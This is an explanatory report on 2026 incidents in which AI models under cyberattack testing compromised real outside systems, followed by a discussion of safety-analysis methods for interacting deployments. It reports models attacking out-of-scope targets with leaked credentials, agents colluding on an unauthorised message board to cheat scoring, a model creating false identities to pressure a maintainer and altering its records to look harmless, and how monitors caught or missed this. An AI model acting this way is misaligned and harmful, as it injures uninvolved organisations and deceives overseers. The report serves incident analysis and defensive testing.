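| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into an unrelated system and read one person's personal information | The model used up its text budget |

These failures were rare enough to escape ordinary checks. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so someone who read 500 randomly chosen transcripts would have had about a 2% chance of seeing one. Automated monitoring was also difficult. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* points out that existing tools flag legitimate behaviour too, because attacks are normal in the logs of a cyberattack test. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, the two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had not detected anything.

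In the Mythos 5 incident, the model published its package on PyPI, the public site where most Python programmers get their software. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security companies, which automatically install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials during this process, and Mythos 5 used them to get into that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

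The owner of the scanner, which was meant to protect people from malicious packages, had also relied on an assumption about isolation. Installing suspicious software is safe if the scanner's environment contains nothing worth stealing, but this one contained working credentials. Through the scanner, Anthropic's decision to run models without safeguards therefore affected a company that had no contract with Anthropic or Irregular.

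Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. Because these developers shared a supplier, one mistake affected several of them, even though their approvals would have looked independent.

### Which condition would have prevented the harm?

For each condition, investigators can ask whether the harm would still have happened without it. Anthropic tested several of these possibilities by replaying parts of the recorded runs with one thing changed.

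| Change | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Seal the environment | Prevents all four incidents, because the models used an open connection and did not have to break a barrier |
| Turn on the safeguards against cyberattacks | Blocks the three incidents that Anthropic tested, but also the tests themselves |
| Tell Opus 4.7 that access is prohibited | Cuts action against the real company from about 69% of replays to zero |
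| Remind Mythos 5 which systems are in scope | Stops 90% of replays if the reminder comes last, but 40% if the model has taken three more turns since |
| Give the research model a way to abandon the task | The model gives up in every replay soon after it loses its target |
| Remove the credentials from the scanner | The package still runs on 15 systems, but the model can't use that scanner to enter the database |

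Isolation has the clearest effect. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have occurred in an isolated environment, and nothing in the four cases suggests otherwise. Everyone was also relying on isolation for protection. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely depended on this single layer of defence.

The production safeguards are a less useful solution. They flagged each recorded session within its first 7,000 tokens (units of text), probably because the instructions described an attack. They would therefore also have stopped harmless runs, and Anthropic couldn't have measured what its models can do. A tester needs safeguards that allow attacks on the intended target and block everything else, which requires knowing which systems belong to the target.

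Anthropic also tried a narrower safeguard, taken from its coding product, that reviews each action before it takes effect. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's during the incidents, and Anthropic expects this would have been enough to stop both. But it would have denied only 7% of the research model's actions. Anthropic's newer monitors for escapes from test environments reliably catch all of this behaviour, though the company built them after it knew about the incidents.

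Another monitor, which reads transcripts after a run, shows how one safeguard can depend on another. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the whole environment as simulated. When it read the actions without that reasoning, it flagged about half. But the research model's written reasoning helped the monitor, which would probably have missed the incident if the model had not written about the harm. Reading only the actions therefore will not work in every case, and a company may need two monitors that read different parts of the record.

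The instructions also contributed. Irregular says it gave the models the target's name and internal addresses. Anthropic says none of its prompts specified which systems were in scope or limited where the model could search. These accounts can both be true, because a model can be given a target's location without being told that everything else is off limits.

Open internet access, missing safeguards and a model that keeps attacking come close to a minimal unsafe set, because removing any one would have prevented most or all of the harm. Irregular controlled the internet access, and Anthropic controlled the safeguards and the model. The combination doesn't quite meet the strict test for an interaction hazard, because the open connection was a defect in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. However, the defect was easy to overlook, because someone had to consider the internet access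 and the missing safeguards together to see the danger. Irregular considers controlled internet access essential for some realistic tests, and running without safeguards is routine for Anthropic.

### The July and September accounts

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure." Alignment here means whether a model acts as its developers intend. Anthropic reasoned that Claude had mistaken real systems for simulated ones because it had been told it had no internet access, and that this was arguably reasonable. The company was also encouraged that its most recent model had stopped once it identified its target as real.

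The September assessment withdrew much of this. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. It now identified two kinds of misaligned behaviour: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

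The clearest evidence of biased reasoning came from showing Mythos 5's observations, one at a time and without the earlier context, to separate copies of the model. The copies classified 79% of the observations as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled its observations this way in only about 1% of its actions. It could evidently identify the signs, but it interpreted them differently once it had committed to a plan.

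A second experiment tested whether a correct belief would have changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 settled on publishing the package, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model's output acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Even with that statement, the model looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of replays.

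The encouraging observation from July also looked weaker when Anthropic replayed the moment at which the research model had stopped. The model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If it had the same independent chance of backing off in each further ten actions, it would take about 120 actions to reach a 50% chance of having stopped. If its decisions were correlated, it might have continued much longer.

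Opus 4.7, by contrast, usually recognised that the company was real but assumed that it had permission to attack. A record showing that the company had existed for years made no difference, but the explicit prohibition stopped the attacks completely. A reviewer who considered only whether models can tell real systems from simulated ones would have missed this problem.

In its own account, Irregular says the incident with the real company reveals nothing particularly notable about any specific model's capabilities or behaviour, because the site was poorly protected and most leading models could break into it. That is a reasonable point about capability, but it doesn't explain why models attacked the site, and Anthropic's replays suggest that this varied between models.

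To see how newer models would behave, Anthropic built simulated versions of the test in which the only solution was outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The improvement is large, but a rate near one in three would be far too high for a model with no other protection.

Such harm would occur less often in practice than these percentages suggest, because the automated tester was trying to provoke it. The situation was also in fact simulated, and the two newer models caused severe harm only when they said it was. The much lower rate in the original records, about one in 23,500 runs, comes from tests in which a model could usually pursue its task inside the environment. The simulations measure what a model may do after several things have already gone wrong.

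In a separate simulation about leaving a restricted environment, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse than Mythos 5. Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, and Mythos 5.1 in none.

A training decision explains part of the difference. Anthropic had two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had trained on exercises that reward a model for accepting that it can't complete a task. The other did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now considers it a mistake to have left out those exercises. The choice would have looked safer to anyone who assumed that the model would always work inside sealed environments or behind production safeguards.

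The open connection remains just as important an operational failure after the September account, because when a harm requires two conditions, fixing either one prevents it. The evidence about the models does show that Anthropic could not have relied on them to make up for that connection. The evidence that the models' statements differed from their internal representations is much weaker, and Anthropic itself calls it inconclusive.

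Anthropic conducted this assessment itself, and its own models graded much of the material. It has also signed an agreement with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, for an independent investigation lasting at least eight weeks. No findings from it appear to be public as of early December 2026. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a different document, Anthropic's August risk report, and relied solely on that report.

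### Incidents at OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI's incident began in a sealed environment. Its models found a previously unknown flaw, used it to get out, and then accessed systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Sealing Irregular's environment would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but OpenAI's incident shows that a reviewer can't treat isolation as permanent, because a barrier that contained last year's models may not contain the next ones.

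For METR's report on this incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings describes about 1,200 agents that ran in separate test environments but communicated through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on the whole test, and they then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept it. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

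The message board coupled agents that each had their own environment. A reviewer who examined one of them might reasonably have assessed what a single agent could do, but the board let every agent build on the others' work. The investigation doesn't establish what one agent would have achieved alone, so it is unclear how much of the harm depended on this connection. Anthropic's four incidents involved no such coordination because each had a single agent.

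Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that tasks that may have been impossible appear to have motivated the models to cheat. Anthropic's cases fit this pattern. The research model lost its target when the machine automatically shut down after 24 hours. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and then tried eight times to give up, but the command to give up didn't work. The assumption that a task is solvable can therefore matter for safety, even though it seems to concern only the quality of the test.

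The *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes 122 test runs with seven models in July 2026. AISI had deliberately connected the tests to the internet, so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%).

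In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to accept it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases this depended on people being alert, and that no technical barrier would have reliably prevented harm.

| | Anthropic's tests at Irregular | OpenAI's test | AISI's test |
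|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Closed until the models broke out | Open on purpose |
| Assumption that failed | The contractor's environment is sealed | The barrier will hold | Models will use the internet only to get tools |
| Contact between agents | None found in the four incidents | Shared message board | Some agents reused what others had left online |

AISI's case is the most troubling for anyone who relies on approvals, because open internet access was an approved setting. The institute had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. Checking the connection against its approved setting would have found nothing wrong. In some runs, a faulty task prompt also led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it couldn't solve the task within the permitted scope. Checking the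 prompts could have found that fault, but in other runs an agent went outside the permitted scope despite having the instructions it needed.

Agents from different developers can affect each other even when no one has connected them. According to OpenAI (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub access token that another company's agent had left publicly accessible. Separate test environments didn't keep the two agents apart, since both could reach the same public website.

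The UK AISI test also limits what Anthropic's September findings show about Mythos 5. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in its four incidents, but when someone challenged the model's code in the AISI test, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic later judged the model's behaviour in that test severe. The test environment can therefore affect conclusions about how a model misbehaves as much as conclusions about how often it does.

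### Checking the assumptions again before each run

Both companies in the first set of incidents have since moved toward the method carmakers use. Irregular plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers, and to review them before each run. The review matters because someone can register a real website under a fictional company's name at any time. Irregular had checked the name in the Opus 4.7 test when it designed the scenario, but missed a little-known real site.

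Anthropic now asks outside testers who use models with reduced safeguards to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed. They also have to check that the task is solvable, monitor runs as they happen, and look for weaknesses in the environment by having the model being tested try to escape under close supervision. Official guidance also followed the incidents.

One of the new conditions is that testers should write "You should not access the internet" in the instructions instead of "You do not have internet access". The old wording presented the reviewers' assumption to the model as fact. When the assumption was false, this gave the model a reason to think that real systems were simulated. The new wording still applies if the model does have internet access.

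These checks take time, and Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. A program can test for an outside connection in seconds, but an expert may need much longer to find out whether a difficult task is solvable. Removing internet access also makes some tests less realistic. Semafor reported in August that Irregular had cut off internet access entirely until it had a new process for containing models.

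Such checks would only partly have helped AISI. They could have caught the faulty prompts, and AISI is now adding checks that its tasks are correctly specified and solvable. But AISI had also assumed that models would use the internet only to get tools, and no check of the settings could have shown that this was false. In a follow-up on the incident, AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves. Where that isn't possible, approvers can at least record which models an approval covers. If AISI had originally allowed internet access only for the models it had already assessed, the first test of a more capable model would have required a new decision.

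## Finding dangerous combinations before deployment

Telephone companies have sold optional features such as call waiting and call forwarding for decades. Different developers usually add these features at different times and test each one separately. *Feature interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2002) reviews about ten years of research on the resulting conflicts between features.

In a simple example, two phone features each work properly alone but conflict when a customer has both. Call waiting alerts someone who is already on the phone to a second call. Call forwarding on busy sends that call to a different number. The phone can't do both with the same call, so one feature fails to do what the customer expects.

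Conflicts are harder to spot when they involve several people. Suppose Ann blocks calls from her phone to Carl, while Ben forwards calls to Carl when his line is busy. If Ann rings Ben while he is on the phone, she reaches Carl. Both settings are sensible, and the two features may run in different parts of the network.

### How telephone engineers searched for conflicts

Checking every combination by hand was impractical, so researchers tried several other methods.

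| Method | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Quickly rules out combinations that are unlikely to conflict | People still have to analyse the rest |
| Formal methods | Software checks a mathematical description of the features | The number of possible states grows too fast for a complete check |
| Feature manager | A program watches live calls and steps in when two features try to handle the same event | It has little information for choosing between them |
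| Negotiation | Features exchange proposals until they find an acceptable outcome | Older networks gave features almost no way to communicate |

A common formal test resembles the reasoning behind separate approval. If feature F₁ has property P₁ and feature F₂ has property P₂, software checks whether the two together still have both properties. Few of these checks could cover every possible sequence of events, so most covered only selected ones.

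Some feature managers relied on tables that listed which features conflict. A table with an entry for every pair soon becomes unmanageable, since 100 features form 4,950 pairs. Someone also has to update the table for each new feature.

Calder and colleagues think it is too harsh to call the problem unsolved, because formal methods had greatly improved researchers' understanding of it and entrants in two contests had found unexpected conflicts. They admit that a pessimist could disagree, because most experiments involved few features and the researchers already knew about the conflicts.

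According to this research, features often work at first by "accidental" correctness, because nothing has yet broken an unwritten assumption. The same explanation fits the payment fraud, since B's payments were safe while employees happened to be the only people writing the notes.

Filtering is still useful for AI deployments. A company can filter by looking first at deployments that share a file, account or credential, but this can't determine which interactions are bad. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* stresses that some interactions are helpful and that the boundary between good and bad ones is often subjective. For example, when a supplier really does change banks, A's note helps B pay the right account. Someone therefore has to decide which outcomes are unacceptable before a search can be much use.

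### Starting from the loss

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is designed to cover accidents that can happen even when every component meets its requirements (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). The *STPA Handbook* gives the example of a car rental company in Washington State that installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' movement triggered the devices, and the cars were stuck on board until enough tow trucks arrived.

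STPA has four steps:

1. Decide which losses to prevent, and which states of the whole system could lead to them. STPA calls these states hazards.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what can direct each part of the system and what information comes back.
3. For each action a controller can take, identify when it would be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause those unsafe actions, and write requirements to prevent them.

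A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation. Its process model is the information it uses to decide what to do, and unsafe actions often result from errors in it. Thomas (2024) illustrates this with a spacecraft lander. Vibration from the unfolding legs produced a false touchdown signal, so the computer's process model wrongly indicated that the craft was on the ground. The computer turned off the thruster in mid-air, and the lander crashed.

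### STPA on the mail-and-payment example

**Losses and hazards.** The company could lose money it can't recover or a supplier it fails to pay. The system under analysis includes A, B, the notes, the payment system and the employees, because the company has some control over all of them. It doesn't include the fraudster. The main hazard is that the company sends money to an account the supplier doesn't control. This wording leaves out A and B because Leveson and Thomas warn that naming a component too early makes other causes easy to overlook.

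**Control structure.** The next step is to list the controllers and trace where each gets its information.

| Controller | Possible actions | Information it uses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance staff | Set B's limits, cancel a payment, stop B | Whether recent payments look normal | Payment records |
| B | Pay an invoice | The supplier's account number | Shared notes |
| A | Write a note | What the mail contains | Inbox |

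Because A writes to the notes, anyone with an email address can supply the account number that B uses. B also has no information about who owns an account.

**Unsafe control actions.** *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four ways in which an action can be hazardous.

| Type | Example for B's payments |
|---|---|
| A necessary action doesn't happen | B doesn't pay a valid invoice, and the supplier stops deliveries |
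| An unsafe action happens | B pays into an account that the supplier hasn't confirmed |
| The timing is wrong | B pays into a changed account before an employee has had time to check it |
| The action stops too soon or continues too long | B keeps paying into the account after the supplier has reported missing money |

**Causes and requirements.** B could pay into an unconfirmed account because an employee mistyped the number or believed a fraudster. It could also do so because A copied the number from an email into the notes, where it looked like an employee's entry. In that last scenario, A and B both work as their reviewers intended. It leads to this requirement:

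*A must mark account details from outside mail as unconfirmed, and the notes must keep that mark. B must not pay into an account with that mark until an employee has confirmed it with the supplier, using contact details the company already had.*

Neither separate review had a reason to set this requirement, because both reviewers expected an employee to be involved between the mail and the payment. The requirement also has to cover both deployments, because it works only if A adds the mark and B acts on it. A very cautious reviewer of B might still have required confirmation of every new account.

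The other unsafe actions lead to further requirements. If nobody confirms a real change of account, the supplier goes unpaid, so checks need a deadline. A supplier's complaint about missing money would arrive in the inbox, and A would summarise it in the notes, where finance staff who rely on the payment records might not see it. The company therefore also needs a way to get complaints quickly to someone who can stop B.

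STPA led the analyst to A here because it requires tracing where B's information comes from. An analysis done before A existed would have listed only employees as writers, so the company would have had to repeat it when it added A.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Leveson developed the theory behind STPA, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes STPA as labour-intensive and treats its cost as the main obstacle to wider use. Both accounts could be right, because a method that saves time when analysing an aircraft may be too slow for an office agent that someone can set up in an afternoon.

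A language model could do some of this analysis, but using one adds risks. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied STPA to a class of AI-assisted safety tools. The hazards it identified included a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report emailed with unresolved errors.

### What STPA has found in AI agents

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA for an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. The agent can list events, change them and send email. In the paper's example, a user adds an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, then reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues. Reading the calendar and sending email are both legitimate, but the combination exposes private information.

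The team listed the people affected, what each values, and how the agent could harm it. The team derived two requirements from this list. Emails about a change must leave out private information unless the user authorises sharing it, and the agent must promptly notify everyone due to attend.

Doshi and colleagues turned the requirements into precise rules and tested them on a mathematical model of the agent. The checking software quickly found sequences of steps that leaked private data without the rules, but found none once the rules were applied. The agent could still reschedule an event and email the participants under the rules. The software checked every sequence up to a fixed length, which is much more thorough than a few trial runs. But it checked a model rather than a working agent, and the rules protect only information that carries the right privacy label.

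*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside a typical AI company. One unsafe control action is that the safety team shuts down the agent only after it has done harm. A slow approval procedure or a warning stuck in a queue could cause this, even if no component is broken.

One of the other methods, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), examines how normal variations in everyday work can add up to a failure. It produced several hazards that involve more than one part of the company:

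- A monitor that reviews an agent's work after each session may deliver its warning when the company has already accepted the code.
- After a model upgrade, monitors may still have settings that suit the old model.
- Over time, the agent's own code and tests become the standard by which reviewers judge its later work.
- Reviewers see the agent's explanation together with its code, so they may check whether the code matches the explanation instead of assessing it independently.

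Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and had no operating data, so these are possible failures rather than observed ones. They also expect other analysts to draw different control structures and find different hazards. A company therefore can't treat the results as a complete list, but it can use them to decide what to test.

### Eight tests for every pair

Interaction testing relies less on an analyst's judgement, because it covers every small combination of deployments. Suppose a company can turn each of 20 deployments on or off in a test environment. Trying every combination would take more than a million tests, but eight are enough to include every pair of deployments in all four states (both off, both on, and each one on while the other is off).

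In test 1, all 20 deployments are off. Each deployment is on in four of the other seven tests, and no two are on in the same four. There are 35 ways to choose four tests out of seven, which is enough for 20 deployments.

Any two deployments are both off in test 1. They are both on in at least one other test, because two groups of four tests can't fit into seven without overlapping. Since the two groups also differ, each deployment is on in at least one test where the other is off.

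These eight tests could still miss the payment fraud. Suppose the 20 deployments include C, which holds payments to recently changed accounts. The schedule for A, B and C might look like this:

| Test | A: summarises mail | B: pays invoices | C: holds payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | On | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | Off | Off |
| 5 | On | Off | Off |
| 6 | Off | On | On |
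| 7 | Off | On | On |
| 8 | Off | On | Off |

The schedule tests each pair in every combination of on and off, but A and B run together only in test 2, where C is also on and holds the payment. The fraud requires A and B on and C off, so the schedule misses it. Zhang and colleagues reported three-way failures in agents, which is another reason to test more than pairs.

### How many conditions a failure needs

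In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. No failure they reviewed needed more than six conditions to trigger it. In a study of medical device recalls, testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the 109 flaws with enough information to analyse, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions to trigger it. In a study of a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions were enough to trigger over 70% of failures.

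According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, later work covering thousands of failure reports also found no failures that involved more than six interacting variables. If that limit held for a company's systems, testing every combination of six settings would be almost as good as testing everything. A NIST tool generates these tests for combinations of two to six settings.

Kuhn and colleagues estimate that covering every combination of n settings with v possible values each takes at least vⁿ tests, and in practice perhaps two or three times as many. For three on/off settings, that means at least 8 tests and more likely 16 to 24.

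However, these findings come from conventional software, and Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may be less effective when a failure depends on the order of events. The payment fraud does, because A has to write the note before B reads it. If a tester runs B first, the test will miss the fraud even with both deployments on.

An email also has far more possible values than an on/off setting. Testers can group emails into types, such as routine mail, real account changes and fraudulent account changes, then try examples of each. This works if the system treats all emails of one type alike, but a language model may respond differently to two emails that differ only in wording.

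### Why language models need more runs

Conventional software often fails whenever the same conditions recur, so one run of each test may be enough. A language model may fail only occasionally. If a combination fails in a share p of independent runs, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of seeing a failure, n has to be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

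| Runs in which the combination fails | Runs needed for each test | Runs for all eight tests |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 8 |
| 15% | 19 | 152 |
| 1.5% | 199 | 1,592 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 23,960 |

Testing a combination that fails in 1.5% of runs takes about 200 runs. At the rate of the incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, roughly one in 23,500, each test would take about 70,000 runs.

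Testers can reduce this number by creating the dangerous situation in every run, for example by including a fraudulent email instead of waiting for one to appear among thousands of ordinary ones. If B then pays the fraudster in 1.5% of runs, and the company receives 200 such emails a year, it should expect about three fraudulent payments a year. This estimate depends on the test emails being as convincing as real ones.

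A failure in one of the eight tests also doesn't identify its cause, because an average of ten deployments are on in each test. The tester could turn deployments off and repeat the test until only those needed for the failure remain, but each step may take another 200 runs. Once two deployments remain, the four-configuration test can show whether the failure needs both.

### Testing the assembled system

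On/off tests reveal little if the test environment leaves out the connections between deployments. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues recommend assembling all the agents and their supporting systems in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the real environment. Testers should use the configuration the organisation plans to deploy and let the agents interact over many rounds, because some failures take time to develop. They should start with a few agents and a narrow range of actions, then expand both as they gain confidence in the controls.

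For A and B, the sandbox would need a test inbox, a copy of the notes and a payment system that can't send real money. A tester could send the fraudulent email, let A summarise it, add several weeks of ordinary notes, and then give B an invoice. Starting every run with empty notes would be faster but would leave out the delay that helped hide the fraud.

Reid and colleagues also suggest deliberately causing faults wherever agents, memory and tools connect. Testers might delay a response, corrupt a result or make an agent unavailable, then check whether the whole system contains the fault, makes it worse or recovers. Turning off C would show whether the company's protection against fraud depends on that one deployment.

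Requirements that rely on people also need testing. Reid and colleagues propose adding known bad cases to the normal approval queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. To test the payment requirement, the company could include a few fake account changes among real ones on a busy day. If employees approve them without contacting the supplier, the requirement is not being followed in practice.

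Passing such tests is useful evidence only if the tests are valid. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues use "validity" to cover several qualities, including whether a test measures what it claims to, gives consistent results and agrees with what happens in real use. The sandbox's results could differ from real use if its emails are too obviously fake, or if its employees check more carefully because they know about the test.

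Reid and colleagues therefore recommend combining simulations with data from real use, comparisons with a suitable baseline, and deliberate attempts to break the system. Exposure to real consequences should increase only gradually. B could first propose payments without making them, then pay small invoices to long-standing suppliers, and only later use its full €5,000 limit. This limits the losses from any problem the sandbox missed, but a rare failure could still appear only after the limit goes up.

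The 2026 report gives a fairly pessimistic assessment of current methods. Agents and their connections can change during deployment, agents adapt to one another, and repeated runs of large systems can become too expensive. Testers therefore tend to use simplified simulations, which differ widely from what happens in use.

### Systems that belong to someone else

A company usually can't put a partner's system in its sandbox, and the partner can change that system the day after the test. Telephone companies faced the same difficulty when deregulation opened their networks to competitors. A provider could check its own services in advance, but rivals kept the details of theirs private. Calder and colleagues saw no option for rivals' services except to detect conflicts while the services were running. In *Hybrid solutions to the feature interaction problem*, Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2003)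 assumed that competing companies can't or won't exchange information.

A company can often test its own side of an interaction even though no test can establish how a partner's system will behave next month. It can replace the partner's system with a stand-in that behaves as badly as the company is prepared to tolerate. For example, to test whether B relies too much on the mail provider's fraud filter, the company could use a stand-in that lets every fraudulent email through. If the payment controls still work, the company doesn't need to repeat that test each time the provider updates its filter.

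This approach can make a design stricter than necessary, because the real filter may stop most fraud. It also covers only the kinds of bad behaviour that someone has thought of. A stand-in for a supplier's agent might send false account numbers but never try to persuade B that an employee had already confirmed them. Analysts can use STPA to find more cases, since it requires them to consider missing, wrong and late information from each source.

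For the remaining cases, the company needs a check that runs during normal use and can stop an action. Telephone researchers often chose to end the call when two features conflicted, which was crude but did little harm because the caller could ring again. Holding a payment for a day often does little harm too. But delaying an agent's order for urgent medicine could cause serious harm, so a hospital would need another way to place the order before it could safely use such a check.

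## Who can approve a combination

B's owner can hold a payment for a day, but only someone with authority over both A and B can decide whether they may share the notes. Sometimes no one has that authority. Reid and colleagues distinguish three levels of governance by the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents.

| Level | Who can see the coupling | Who can stop it | Controls that remain |
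|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | That organisation, if its records cover all its agents | That organisation | Testing the whole system, changing any agent, shutting everything down |
| Several organisations share agreed rules | Each sees its own side; whoever runs the shared platform may see both | Each can withdraw its own agent; the platform can suspend any of them | Common identities and logs, joint tests, waiting periods |
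| Nobody governs the whole | Nobody sees all of it | Each can stop only its own agent | Narrow permissions, spending limits, distrust of outside input, voluntary standards |

A single company runs both A and B, so it can see the coupling if its records connect the email, the note and the payment. Reid and colleagues recommend logging what passes between agents and giving each agent its own identity, linked to a named person. If several agents used one shared account, the company might be able to tell from the log that something had changed the notes, but not that it was A. The company can also stop either agent immediately. If an agent has started others, the company has to stop those too, or they may keep running without oversight.

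Having both deployments in one company doesn't guarantee this much control. Reid and colleagues count a division or even a team as a separate organisation if it has its own authority. If the finance department runs B, the office manager runs A, and neither can overrule the other, they need to agree on rules or get a decision from someone with authority over both. A company also doesn't control the agents that customers send to its customer service.

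Under shared rules, an organisation can stop its own agent but often can't undo what the agent has already agreed to. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 in an online marketplace. Partway through a negotiation, the company realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit, and the company has to use the marketplace's dispute process. A cooling-off period would have given the company time to cancel, but the marketplace would have had to provide it.

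To investigate such a failure, someone has to join the records from both sides. Reid and colleagues propose common identities for agents and a log that nobody can secretly alter, with each organisation signing the entries for its own agents. A signature commits the organisation to an entry, though it doesn't prove that the entry is true.

An agent can also stop operating under the shared rules while it is running, for instance if another party persuades it to move to an outside channel. In a demonstration that Reid and colleagues cite, the security company Zenity Labs used a prompt injection to make an OpenClaw agent accept messages from an attacker's bot on Telegram. An approval based on the shared platform's controls would no longer reflect where that agent was operating.

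On the open internet, it can be hard even to count the parties involved. Reid and colleagues report that researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents. An agent that cheats can return under a different name. Technical standards for verifying agents' identities exist, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials. Nobody can halt a failure that spreads across several platforms, and it is unclear whether an operator that tried would have legal protection.

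Test results also go out of date faster there. Reid and colleagues describe a booking agent that passes its tests alongside a few other agents, then six months later competes with dozens for the same places. A company can still approve its own agent in these conditions, but it has to assume the others may behave badly.

### What the EU AI Act treats as one system

The EU AI Act mostly regulates AI systems one at a time. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider specifies, including the context and conditions of that use. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has someone develop it, and supplies or uses it under their own name. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems." Providers of high-risk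 systems have to consider the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse.

Whether the payment fraud counts as foreseeable misuse depends on the instructions B's provider wrote. If they say that only employees may write to the notes, running B alongside A falls outside B's intended purpose, and the provider could easily have foreseen that a customer would own another agent that writes notes. If they don't mention who writes the notes, B is paying routine invoices as intended. The provider still has to consider the risks of intended use, but the definition of misuse no longer prompts it to consider other AI systems.

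According to the European Commission's *Annex IV*, the technical documentation required by the Act must also describe, where applicable, how a system interacts, or can be used to interact, with outside software, including other AI systems. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release and, where relevant, to analyse their interaction with other AI systems. These duties are useful, but they fall on the provider, who may have thousands of customers and not know what else each one runs. The customer knows this but doesn't write the documentation. A company that builds both systems for its own use is the provider of both, so it has the duty and the information.

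Starting A would probably not trigger a new assessment of B. The Act defines a substantial modification as an unplanned change to an AI system that affects its compliance or alters its intended purpose, and starting A changes only B's surroundings.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. Amendments delaying the rules for high-risk systems took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The law firm VdA gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Even then, the rules probably won't cover A or B, because summarising mail and paying invoices are not high-risk uses under the Act. They would cover an agent that decides who gets public benefits.

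The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. For the most advanced of these models, the Act recognises "systemic risk", which includes harm that can spread widely through the supply chain. However, that risk has to come from the model's own advanced capabilities, whereas the payment fraud needs only an ordinary summary and payment.

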